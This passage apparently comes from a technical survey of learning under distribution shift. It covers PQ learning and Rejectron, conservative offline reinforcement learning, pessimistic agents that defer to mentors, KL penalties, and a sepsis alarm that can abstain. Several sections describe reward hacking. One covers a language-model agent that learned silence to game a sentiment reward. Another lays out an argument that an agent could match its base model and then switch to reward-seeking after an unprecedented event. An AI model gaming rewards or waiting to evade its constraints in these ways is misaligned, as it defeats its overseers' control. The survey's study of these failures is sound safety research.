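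This guarantee fails if the true rule isn't on the list. For example, if fights actually start when two rivals meet, the remaining pairs could all agree on a wrong prediction. Li and colleagues left this case as an open problem. Taylor and colleagues noted that a later version of the framework handles some of these cases, but may need a number of labels that grows exponentially with the number of variables, even for linear rules. They also noted that efficient methods were known only for simple families, such as short lists of rules.

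Some rules that look simple are also hard to learn without guessing. Suppose a machine is safe only when certain switches are on, and the learner has to find out which of 40 switches matter. A learner that is allowed to guess can do this with at most 41 mistakes, but one that isn't can need around a million "I don't know" answers, ignoring constants. A threshold on a number line is worse, because the adversary can keep choosing numbers between the highest known safe value and the lowest known unsafe one, forcing an unlimited number of "I don't know" answers.

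### Two sources of data

Goldwasser and colleagues made thresholds learnable by letting the learner see a batch of new cases before deciding which ones to answer. In their framework, PQ learning, P is the source of the training examples and Q is the source of the cases in use. The learner receives $n$ labelled examples from P and $n$ unlabelled ones from Q, with no assumption about how P and Q are related. It returns a classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs on which to use it. If $f$ is the correct rule, the learner has to keep two quantities small:

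$$\text{err}_Q = \Pr_{x \sim Q}[h(x) \neq f(x) \text{ and } x \in S], \qquad \text{rej}_P = \Pr_{x \sim P}[x \notin S]$$

Rejectron's guarantee limits two error rates: the share of new cases that the system accepts and gets wrong, and the share of fresh cases of the familiar kind that it rejects.

The guarantee limits rejections of familiar cases, drawn from P, rather than new ones, drawn from Q, because a safe learner may have to reject everything from Q if Q has nothing in common with P. When the two overlap, the limit also restricts rejections of new cases. The rejection rate on Q is at most $\text{rej}_P$ plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. If a system rejects 2% of familiar cases and the distance is 0.3, it rejects at most 32% of new ones.

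As on Chow's curve, $\text{err}_Q$ is a share of all cases, and PQ learning doesn't limit the selective risk. If a system rejects 950 of 1,000 new cases and gets ten of the other 50 wrong, its $\text{err}_Q$ is 1%, but its selective risk is 20%.

### Rejectron on a number line

Rejectron is Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm for PQ learning. It looks for rules that agree with the classifier on the training examples but disagree with it on many of the new inputs, and it rejects the new inputs on which any of these rules disagrees with the classifier.

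Suppose a machine becomes faulty above some unknown temperature. Engineers have ten labelled readings, safe at 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 degrees and faulty at 60, 70, 80 and 90. They also have ten new readings without labels, at 8, 18, 28, 40, 42, 43, 44, 50, 65 and 85. The candidate rules are all the possible thresholds. The engineers set a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of 0.15.

1. Rejectron trains an ordinary classifier $h$ on the labelled readings. Any threshold between 30 and 60 fits them, and training happens to return 45.
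2. It gives every other threshold $c$ a score, which is the share of new readings that Rejectron still accepts and on which $c$ disagrees with $h$, minus $\Lambda$ times the share of training readings on which they disagree. The weight $\Lambda$ is normally $n+1$, here 11. A single disagreement on a training reading therefore subtracts 1.1, which is more than any candidate can gain.
3. A threshold of 35 agrees with $h$ on all the training readings but disagrees on 40, 42, 43 and 44, so its score is 0.4. This is the highest possible score and exceeds 0.15, so Rejectron rejects everything from 35 up to 45.
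4. It scores the thresholds again on what remains. The best is now a threshold such as 55, which disagrees with $h$ only on the reading of 50. Its score of 0.1 is within the tolerance, so Rejectron stops.

The final system labels readings below 35 "safe" and readings of 45 or more "faulty", and rejects those in between. It still accepts the reading of 50 and could mislabel it, but that would be only one error in ten new readings. A learner that required all the fitting thresholds to agree would also reject 50. This makes little difference on a number line, but Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, note that with other families of rules, requiring agreement can mean rejecting every new case, even when P and Q are the same.

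The errors stay within the tolerance because the correct rule is itself one of the candidates. If $h$ disagreed with it on accepted readings that made up more than 15% of all the new readings, the correct rule would score above 0.15 and Rejectron couldn't have stopped. Each round rejects more than 15% of the new readings, so there can be at most six rounds. Rejectron never rejects a training reading, so with enough training readings it is unlikely to reject many fresh readings from the same source.

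Rejectron needs only ordinary training on an artificial dataset to find the best candidate. The dataset contains $\Lambda$ copies of each training example, labeled by $h$, and one copy of each new case that Rejectron still accepts, with the opposite of $h$'s label. The rule that makes the fewest mistakes on this dataset has the highest score.

### What the guarantee costs in data

With probability at least $1-\delta$, Rejectron achieves $\text{err}_Q \le 2\varepsilon^*$ and $\text{rej}_P \le \varepsilon^*$, where

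$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

and the engineers set the tolerance to $\varepsilon^*$. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the candidate rules can label in every possible way. For thresholds it is 1, because no threshold can label 40 as faulty and 50 as safe.

With 10,000 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled readings and $\delta = 0.05$, this limits errors to 19% of new cases and rejections to 9% of familiar ones. With a million of each, the limits are 2.2% and 1.1%. Actual results may be much better, because the limits hold even for the worst possible Q.

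When training and test data come from the same distribution, the error bound in ordinary learning falls roughly in proportion to $d/n$, so ten times as much data makes it ten times lower. Rejectron's bounds fall with $\sqrt{d/n}$, so the same improvement takes about 100 times as much data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no PQ learner can do better for some families of rules.

Rejectron also works against an adversary who knows everything about $h$. It chooses what to reject only after seeing the adversary's inputs, so if many of them exploit the same mistake, another rule that fits the training data will disagree with $h$ on those inputs.

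### Repeated letters and capital letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version of Rejectron on handwriting. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters and made two test sets, each half ordinary letters and half unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar half of the first set consisted of capitals. For the second, they imitated a spammer by making 3,000 copies of one misclassified image for each letter, changing the brightness of a single pixel very slightly in each copy.

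The researchers tested a simplified version of the algorithm. They trained one model to distinguish training images from test images and rejected any image that looked enough like a test image. In both settings, a suitable threshold gave few errors on accepted images and few rejections of familiar letters.

They compared Rejectron with SelectiveNet, the network with a built-in reject option, which chooses what to reject without seeing the new images. On the test set with capitals, SelectiveNet rejected 46% of the images, mostly capitals, and got only 0.8% wrong. On the spammer's test, it rejected 24% and had an error rate of 77%. That error rate is too high to describe the whole test set, half of which was ordinary letters, so it presumably covers only the altered images.

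Seeing unlabelled cases gave a clear advantage only against the attack that used repeated mistakes. That attack was also crude, since a simple check for duplicates would probably catch its 24,000 near-copies of eight images. The researchers describe the experiments as a proof of concept.

### How much weight to give familiar cases

The weight $\Lambda$ controls the trade-off between rejecting familiar cases and letting errors through. Rejectron can reject at most a fraction $1/\Lambda$ of its training examples. At the usual value, $\Lambda = n+1$, it can't reject any of the $n$ examples, which is appropriate if every label is right and some candidate rule fits them all.

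A wrong training label changes this result. Suppose the machine actually becomes faulty at 27 degrees, but someone recorded the reading of 30 as safe. Of the ten new readings, four are between 27 and 30 and six are above 60. The classifier's threshold is still 45, so it labels the four lower readings "safe". The correct rule disagrees with it on those four and on one training reading, so with $\Lambda = 11$ its score is $0.4 - 1.1 = -0.7$. This is below the tolerance, so Rejectron accepts all four errors. With $\Lambda = 2$, the score is $0.4 - 0.2 = 0.2$, which exceeds the tolerance, so Rejectron rejects the region from 27 to 45, including the four misclassified readings and the training reading at 30.

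Lowering $\Lambda$ therefore rejects more familiar cases to avoid errors on new ones. If the best candidate rule gets a share $\eta$ of the training labels wrong, the limit on errors includes a term of $2\Lambda\eta$ and the limit on rejections includes a term of $2/\Lambda$. The table gives these terms when $\eta$ is 1%. It leaves out the best rule's error rate on new cases and the terms that shrink with more data.

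| $\Lambda$ | Errors on new cases | Rejections of familiar cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 40% |
| 10 | 20% | 20% |
| 20 | 40% | 10% |
| 100 | no limit | 2% |

Bringing both terms down to 2% would require labels that the best rule fits 99.99% of the time, with $\Lambda = 100$. Part of this weakness is unavoidable, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some problems the two rates must add up to at least $\sqrt{\eta/8}$ on average, which is 3.5% when $\eta$ is 1%. Engineers also have to know roughly how large $\eta$ is to choose $\Lambda$. An $\eta$ of 1% would be optimistic in medicine, where experts often disagree about a diagnosis.

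### Charging for each abstention

Kalai and Kanade returned to a fixed penalty per abstention, as in Chow's rule, but applied it only to the new cases. The penalty is 1 for an error and $\alpha$ for an abstention. Their algorithm treats every rule that fits the training examples as possibly true and chooses the abstentions that minimize the worst-case loss across those rules.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 in the original temperature example, with correct labels. Abstaining on 40, 42, 43, 44 and 50 gives a loss of $5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$, or 0.05 per new reading. Answering 50 would reduce that loss by 0.01 per reading but add 0.1 to the worst case. So this method abstains on 50, which Rejectron accepted.

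The expected loss per new case is at most

$$\alpha \cdot \text{TV}(P,Q) + \frac{2d\log_2 3n}{n},$$

where $\text{TV}$ is the total variation distance. For thresholds with $n = 10{,}000$, the second term is only 0.3%. If P and Q are the same, the first term is zero and the limit is like the one for ordinary learning. The method avoids Rejectron's slower rate because it doesn't separately limit rejections of familiar cases. But its limit applies to the average loss over possible samples, and one unlucky sample can do worse.

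The distance between P and Q can also overstate the need to abstain. If training temperatures are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and new ones from 0 to 50, the distance is 0.5. But each new temperature is only twice as common as it was in training, so the classifier's error rate can at most double. Kalai and Kanade's full result accounts for this, and the algorithm may not need to abstain at all.

### Making it run in reasonable time

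Rejectron assumes that a program can find the rule with the fewest mistakes on any dataset. This is easy for thresholds but NP-hard for many other simple families. Engineers can substitute ordinary neural network training, as Goldwasser and colleagues did with the letters, but then the guarantee no longer applies.

*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) avoids this problem by assuming that the training data follow a standard pattern, such as a bell curve in every direction. Its algorithm looks for polynomials whose squares are on average much larger on the new cases than on the training data. For instance, if the average of $x^2$ is 1 in training and 10 among the new cases, many new cases must be far from zero, and the algorithm rejects the region where $x^2$ is large. Almost all the cases it rejects this way are unfamiliar, so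 it loses few familiar ones.

For straight boundaries, earlier methods took time that grew exponentially with some power of the number of measurements. Goel and colleagues' algorithm takes polynomial time for a fixed tolerance $\varepsilon$, but that can still be far too long. With noisy labels, the polynomial's exponent grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^4$, which is 10,000 for a tolerance of 0.1, ignoring constants.

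They also improved a cruder approach, in which a learner may reject a whole batch of new cases if it detects a shift. Earlier algorithms of this kind could reject a batch because of a tiny shift, while theirs tolerate a moderate one.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that, without assumptions about the data, deciding whether to reject a whole batch is about as hard as judging each case. A learner that rejects a batch has in effect told the new cases apart from the training examples. One can use this distinction to divide the inputs into regions and run the learner again on each. Eventually each region is one that the learner accepts, one with almost only new cases, or one with almost only training examples. The system rejects inputs in the second kind of region, and its answers in the third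 kind hardly matter because so few new cases fall there.

Researchers already had strong evidence that PQ learning of straight boundaries is intractable for arbitrary data, and the proof extends that evidence to learners that reject whole batches. But Klivans and colleagues also showed that a learner can learn straight boundaries efficiently from any training data if it can ask for the labels of inputs of its own choice before it sees the new cases. An engineer with a good simulator could supply such labels, but a hospital couldn't, because it can't create patients with the features the learner chooses.

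*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) made the polynomial approach much faster for several families of rules, again assuming a well-behaved pattern in the training data. One family is lists of alternatives, such as "fever and low blood pressure, or fever and a fast pulse". The algorithm compares the new cases with the training data separately for inputs the classifier labels "yes" and those it labels "no", which lets it use a weaker kind of approximation.

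They also tightened the limit on errors when labels are noisy. If the same rule is best for the training data and for both sources combined, and it gets 1% of the training labels wrong, then rejecting 10% of familiar cases limits errors from this noise to 20% of new cases, compared with 40% for Rejectron in the table.

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends the idea to imitation learning, where a system copies an expert's actions. The system can hand control back to the expert if its environment no longer responds as it did in training.

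### When the assumptions fail

All these guarantees for classifiers assume that the correct label for a given input stays the same, at least in most cases. This assumption failed for the air pollution sensor in winter, so Rejectron could accept its winter readings and get them wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that detecting illegal images is a better fit, because under the law they cite, whether an image is illegal depends only on the image itself. But they note that the correct labels would change if the law did.

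Rejectron also needs a large batch of new cases before it decides what to reject. A system trained on lung scans from before 2019 would have had no examples of COVID-19. Rejectron might have detected a cluster of unusual scans, but only after enough patients had arrived, and the first patients would have needed an answer sooner. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the algorithm in retrospect, such as by checking each day's images for ones to block later, which helps if a late correction is still useful. Someone also has to repeat the process whenever Q changes, since a spammer who learns which messages the system accepts can look for new mistakes among them.

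Even when every assumption holds, the system could send nearly all the unfamiliar scans to radiologists in the middle of a pandemic.

The rejected cases may also come mainly from people who are underrepresented in the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning for facial analysis software that is inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, because rejecting some groups more often than others can also do harm. They recommend collecting more representative data even if it costs more, or in some cases not using machine learning at all.

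## Agents trained to avoid actions missing from their data

The guarantees in the last section apply to systems that label the cases they receive. Extrapolation is more dangerous in an agent, a program that chooses actions, because the agent picks the action with the highest predicted value and so tends to pick actions it has overestimated. Suppose an agent correctly estimates that a familiar action is worth 5, but estimates an untried action at 8 when it is really worth 2. A classifier with a similar error does harm only when the affected case comes up, but the agent chooses the untried action every time.

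This happens even if the estimates are right on average. Suppose every untried action is worth 2 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3. The highest of ten estimates is then 6.6 on average, the highest of 100 is 9.5 and the highest of 1,000 is 11.7. All of these exceed the familiar action's 5, and having more options raises the estimated value of the agent's choice without raising its true value. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves a similar result for a program that generates $N$ answers and returns the one that an imperfect reward model scores highest. It constructs a bad case in which the guaranteed loss grows with $\sqrt{N}$ up to a ceiling.

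### Learning from old records

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to collect as much reward as possible. An agent usually learns by trying actions, which is unacceptable in a power station or an intensive care unit. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the alternative, in which the agent learns only from existing data.

Many such agents learn a function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Training moves each estimate towards a target:

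$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $r$ is the recorded reward, $s'$ is the situation that followed, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. The maximum covers all actions available in $s'$, including those that nobody has tried.

One overestimate can therefore spread to other estimates. Suppose a recorded step earns nothing and leads to the choice between 5 and 8. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its target is 7.2, although the best the agent can get is 4.5. The step is in the data, but its value is now too high, and so are the values of the steps before it. An agent that could act would try the action valued at 8, receive 2 and correct the estimate, but as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, there is no corrective signal offline.

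### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a penalty to the training objective. The version they used in most of their experiments is

$$\min_Q\; \alpha\, E_s\Big[\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - E_{a \sim \text{data}}[Q(s,a)]\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,E\big[(Q(s,a) - \text{target})^2\big]$$

The last term is the usual prediction error. The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum, so the bracket is roughly the gap between the highest estimate in a situation and the average estimate for the actions people took there. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much this gap counts.

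In the example, every record shows the familiar action. The bracket equals 3.05 when the estimates are 5 for the familiar action and 8 for the untried one. It would fall to 0.05 if the untried action's estimate were 2, so training pushes that estimate down. If the two estimates were independent, this would not worsen the fit to the data, because no record shows the untried action. But a neural network uses the same weights for both. Suppose that lowering the untried action's estimate by 4 also lowers the familiar one's by 1.

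| $\alpha$ | Familiar action (worth 5) | Untried action (worth 2) | Reward the agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 5 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 5 |

At $\alpha = 1$, the network's estimate for the familiar action is off by 1.2, although it could have fitted the records perfectly. The designers accept this training error in exchange for a better choice of action. The choice changes only once $\alpha$ exceeds 2/3. At smaller positive values, the agent fits the records worse and still takes the bad action. The penalty would also keep the agent from the untried action if that action were really worth 10, and the agent would then receive 5 less than it could have.

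Kumar and colleagues proved that with a large enough $\alpha$, the estimated value of the agent's policy is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. The simplest case is a single decision with unlimited data. If the policy always takes an action that makes up a share $q$ of the records, the version they analysed gives

$$\hat{V} = V - \alpha\left(\frac{1}{q} - 1\right)$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate is 0.1 too low for an action that appears in half the records, 0.9 too low for one in a tenth of them, and 9.9 too low for one in a hundredth. With limited data, the penalty also has to outweigh chance errors in the records, so $\alpha$ can be smaller when there are more records.

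The bound applies to the policy's average value in each situation, not to every action separately. The proof assumes that each action appears at least occasionally in every recorded situation, so strictly it doesn't cover an action that nobody has tried. The bound holds for tables of values, linear functions and some neural networks, but Kumar and colleagues left deep networks in general to future work. It is a bound on reward, so it doesn't account for harms that the reward leaves out.

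### The results in 2020

Kumar and colleagues tested conservative Q-learning mainly on D4RL, a collection of fixed datasets from simulated robots. Scores are scaled so that random behaviour gets about 0 and an expert about 100. On expert records of a running robot, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm scored −1.9, while copying the recorded actions scored 107 and conservative Q-learning scored 105. The data contained plenty of good examples but no records of what goes wrong when a robot does something else.

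When the records mixed expert and random behaviour, copying scored 1.3 and conservative Q-learning scored 92.5. Conservative Q-learning could pick out the better actions in the records, which an imitator can't do. It also combined parts of different routes through mazes, scoring 54 and 61 on two medium-sized mazes where copying scored 0. But copying did better on one dataset of a robotic hand turning a pen, scoring 57 to about 40.

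The estimates were also too low, as the theory predicts. For one hopping robot, the method underestimated its policy's value by 43. Taking the lowest estimate from several networks, a common precaution, overestimated the value by 3.7 million with two networks and by 24,000 with 20.

### How much pessimism is enough?

Conservative Q-learning applies the general principle of pessimism, which is to subtract a penalty from an action's estimated value where the data are thin. Suppose a familiar action has an estimated value of 5 with a margin of error of 0.5, and an untried one has an estimated value of 8 with a margin of 7. A pessimistic agent subtracts the margins, compares 4.5 with 1, and chooses the familiar action. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes the main theoretical benefit of pessimism, which is that the agent can do about as well as any one policy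 that the data cover well. Without pessimism, the guarantees require data that cover every policy the agent might choose.

That guarantee is strong when the data come from good decisions and weak when they don't. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) shows this with two slot machines. The first pays out half the time and is the only one in the data. A sufficiently pessimistic agent plays it forever. Suppose another agent has 100 plays and spends the first ten on the second machine. If that machine pays out 90% of the time, the agent stays with it and wins about 90 times instead of 50. If it pays out 10% of the time, the agent returns to the first machine and wins about 46 times. Trying the second machine is a good bet, provided that a losing play does no harm beyond using up one of the 100 plays.

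Ni and colleagues built on this idea with an agent that trains on many simulated versions of the world that fit the data, and adapts to the real one as it acts. They compared it with leading conservative methods on 33 datasets. It was among the best on five of 11 low-quality datasets and five of seven medium-quality ones with moderate coverage, but on only three of 15 with decent quality and narrow coverage. Records from a well-run factory or hospital probably look most like this last group, because competent staff rarely take unusual actions.

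When Ni and colleagues added a small penalty to their agent, its average score on the 12 main robot datasets stayed at about 80, while the largest penalty lowered it to 57. The effect varied widely between datasets. A penalty raised the score on one hopping dataset from 54 to 106, but even the smallest lowered the average on four mazes from 43 to 5. Ni and colleagues picked two other settings for each dataset by testing agents in the true environment, as is common in this field. A hospital can't test agents that way, so it would have to choose its penalty with much less information.

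Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that the pattern of the penalty matters more than its size. If an agent estimates the right action's value at 5 and the wrong one's at 2, subtracting 10 from both doesn't change its choice, but subtracting 4 from the first alone makes it pick the wrong action. They proved that very large penalties can be harmless if they respect the symmetries of the task, and that a much milder penalty that breaks those symmetries can do worse. In their example, a robot arm trains at four positions around a circle and has to work at all the others. If there is less data from one position, a penalty based on coverage will be uneven there for reasons unrelated to the task.

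Developers of language models use pessimism to limit reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting errors in the reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of unusual answers before choosing among them. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several existing rules are special or approximate cases of one formula:

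$$\tilde{r} = -\beta \log E\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

Suppose an answer is equally likely to deserve 10 or 0. The formula gives it about 4.9 when $\beta$ is 100, 3.8 when it is 10 and 0.7 when it is 1. The result approaches the average, 5, as $\beta$ increases and the worst case, 0, as $\beta$ falls. An answer that certainly deserves 4 would score higher than this one when $\beta$ is 10 or 1.

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that more conservative training can increase reward hacking later. They trained one language model at three levels of conservatism, then trained it further against a learned reward. Their measure of hacking rose from 31 to 43 to 146 as conservatism increased, but three results fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. They explained the rise by saying that conservatism makes the model's answers less varied, yet its word choices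 were almost equally varied at all three levels. The finding is worth testing again but is too weak to guide a design.

### Pessimism with a mentor

With the slot machines, the agent can always recover from a bad choice by going back to the first machine. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent for worlds where some mistakes are permanent. The agent assigns each possible model of the world a probability based on the evidence so far. It selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a chosen share $\beta$, then picks the policy with the best worst case among them.

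Suppose four models have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%. The familiar action gives a reward of 5 in all of them. The untried action gives a reward of 8 in the first two and 0 in the third. With $\beta = 0.85$, the agent considers only the first two models and takes the untried action. With $\beta = 0.95$, it also considers the third and takes the familiar action.

The agent can also let a mentor act, and it is more likely to do so when the mentor might achieve much more than the agent would in its worst case. If every option has a worst case of zero, the agent always defers. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability of deferring falls to zero.

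Their safety result concerns events that have never happened, such as an explosion at a plant. For every such event, there is a model that matches the real world exactly until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence before the event can lower this model's probability relative to the true one. If $\beta$ is high enough to include this model, the worst case for causing the event is zero reward, so the agent does something else or defers. The designers don't need to describe the event or even think of it, which is what Yudkowsky wanted for the poisons.

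The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most $1-\beta$ divided by the model's starting probability. If the starting probability is one in a billion, keeping the risk below 1% requires a $\beta$ within a hundred-billionth of 1. Watching the mentor for a long period first could raise the starting probability. But the agent avoids unprecedented good events for the same reason it avoids bad ones. Also, no computer could run the agent with a rich enough list of models.

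In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved that, in general, an algorithm either asks its mentor constantly or almost certainly causes a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour comes from a family of rules that can be learned when mistakes are harmless, the rate of asking and the chance of catastrophe can both fall to zero. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended this to agents that must also earn reward. Their agent asks for help in unfamiliar situations and applies what it learns to similar ones.

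This approach slows learning. Ignoring constants, halving the bound on the agent's average shortfall takes 16 times as many steps if one number describes each situation, and about four million times as many if ten numbers do.

### Staying close to an imitator

Developers of language models can discourage strange behaviour with a method that uses fewer resources. They first train a base model to predict human text, then train an agent from it to earn reward, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. They usually measure this movement by the KL divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the agent's probability of an action and the base model's, averaged over the actions the agent takes. If the agent always does something the base model would do 1% of the time, the divergence is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats. If the base model would never do it, the divergence is infinite.

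*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that the base model only predicts what the trusted person would do, so an agent can stay close to the model and still be far from the person. Suppose the person would never take some action, but the model gives it a probability of one in 1,000 because nothing in the data rules it out. The model is still very accurate, with a divergence of only 0.001 nats from the person to the model. If an agent always takes the action, the divergence from the agent to the model is just 6.9 nats, while the divergence from the agent to the person is infinite.

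New situations make this worse, because an imitator that reasons carefully has to guess what the person would do. For any model of the person, there is another that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then pursues reward regardless of the consequences, and data from before the event can't separate the two. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, the second model keeps roughly a millionth ($2^{-20}$) of the first one's probability. An agent could therefore wait for the event and then switch, with a penalty of no more than about 14 nats over the rest of its life. Cohen and Hutter's safety proof uses almost the same construction, but there the suspicion that evidence can't remove makes the agent cautious instead of permitting the switch.

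More data helps very little, because something simple and new can always happen. The argument also assumes that near-maximal reward is dangerous, which is plausible if the reward measures what people want imperfectly and the agent is capable enough to exploit the errors.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. An agent played a teacher, and Mixtral played the student. The agent earned more reward when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. Mixtral was also the base model, and the agent could diverge from it by only 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation.

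The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student tends to fall silent too, and the classifier rates an empty reply as neutral, which earns half the maximum reward. With 20 nats, most of the agent's divergence from the base model came early, because once a transcript contains several empty turns, the base model itself predicts more of them. Even with 10 nats, the agents were often silent. GPT-3.5, comparing pairs of transcripts, rated the base model's teaching above the 10-nat agents' 85% of the time and above the 20-nat agents' 89% of the time.

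A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour with a probability of about one in 22,000. The researchers doubted that a teacher keeps saying nothing to a student in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent was further from human behaviour than from the imitator, as expected from the argument. The results come from one task and six trained agents, since the researchers discarded a seventh that had learned too little. They show that an agent can diverge little from the imitator and still turn it towards simple, unhelpful behaviour. The experiment doesn't test the claim about dangerous behaviour after a new event, for which Cohen and colleagues say their systems were too weak.

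An alternative to restricting divergence is to steer training towards regions where the reward model is more accurate. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) takes this approach, which worked better than a KL penalty in a range of language-model experiments. The method reduces errors in the reward but doesn't provide a guarantee for new situations.

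### An imitator that leaves some probability unused

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base model with a pessimistic imitator, which assigns each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of the person being imitated assigns it.

| Teacher's next turn | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain | 70% | 60% | 65% | 60% |
| Ask a question | 30% | 39% | 32% | 30% |
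| Say nothing | 0% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 10% |

The probabilities of the three actions add up to 90%, and the imitator asks a person for help the remaining 10% of the time. If one of the models is correct, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the real person would. So an agent that stays within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the person, and can't do anything that the person would never do.

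Nobody yet knows how to compute this for a large language model. One could compare several trained networks instead, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this when a catastrophe is possible, because all the networks might miss the same possibility.

The proposal also depends on someone being available to answer the agent's requests. An earlier proof shows that the sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking is finite, so requests become rarer, but they could still be numerous. A probability of $1/\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$ meets this condition and would mean about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. That is manageable for a system that drafts letters if the requests can wait. A car on a motorway would need an answer before a person could understand the question, so its real fallback would be to slow down and stop.

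A more basic limitation is that these agents can improve on their data only by selecting and combining things people have already done. Conservative Q-learning did far better than the average behaviour in its mixed datasets. In an example from Cohen and Hutter, the mentor chooses heads or tails at random, although heads gives twice the reward, and the agent learns to choose heads more often. But if no doctor has tried the best treatment for a disease, these agents won't find it. Cohen and colleagues accept that their approach could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

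### Evidence from systems in use

Some companies have deployed offline reinforcement learning, but the published results measure efficiency and engagement, not harm. *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports the most direct test of the penalty, a live trial on a website that decides when to notify its users. The learned policy did worse than the existing system without the conservative penalty, but when the penalty was added, the site sent fewer notifications and people visited more. This is good evidence that the penalty helps outside simulations, though mistakes in this setting can at worst annoy users.

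*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a controller trained on historical records and used in four coal-fired power plants in China, where it improved combustion efficiency. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% in live experiments at two buildings, with a system that learned from offline data and had to stay within operating limits. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024), an earlier system for Google's data centres sent each action to a local controller, which verified it before it was carried out. Those checks and limits may have done more for safety than the training did, and the reported savings are not evidence either way.

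For the pessimistic agents that ask a mentor, and for the cautious imitator, there is no evidence from real use at all.

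## A sepsis alarm that can answer "indeterminate"

COMPOSER, a sepsis alarm, has faced a harder test than these agents, because nurses have used it on real patients and its developers counted deaths. Researchers at the University of California San Diego designed it to abstain when a patient's data look too different from the examples it learned from. They tested it first on stored records and then in two emergency departments.

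### Why most sepsis alerts are wrong

Early treatment of sepsis saves lives, so many hospitals run a program that continually recalculates each patient's risk and alerts staff when the risk is too high. But few patients are about to develop sepsis at any given moment, so most alerts are false even when the program is fairly accurate. Suppose 30 of 1,000 patients will soon have sepsis. An alarm that detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 7% of the others raises 24 correct alerts and 68 false ones.

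Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version separated septic patients from others better than the old one, but its precision was only 13% to 26% at thresholds that caught 60% of septic patients. Those thresholds ranged from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale, so a setting that suits one hospital could be badly wrong for another.

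False alerts take up time, and staff may learn to ignore them. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* reports that interviewed clinicians rarely found sepsis alerts accurate or informative.

A false alert can also lead to unnecessary antibiotics, but few studies have measured this harm. In *A case–control study evaluating the unnecessary use of intravenous broad-spectrum antibiotics*, over a third of emergency patients who received these drugs for suspected sepsis had no confirmed or suspected bacterial infection. Those patients had met the criteria of a simple checklist, so the result doesn't directly measure the effect of a learned alarm. *Clinical Outcomes for Emergency Department Presentations of Sepsis*, a review of programmes that speed up sepsis treatment, found only three papers that reported on adverse effects. Two found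 no increase in the harms they tracked. In the third, the rate at which laboratories found multidrug-resistant bacteria rose from 0.35% to 0.72%.

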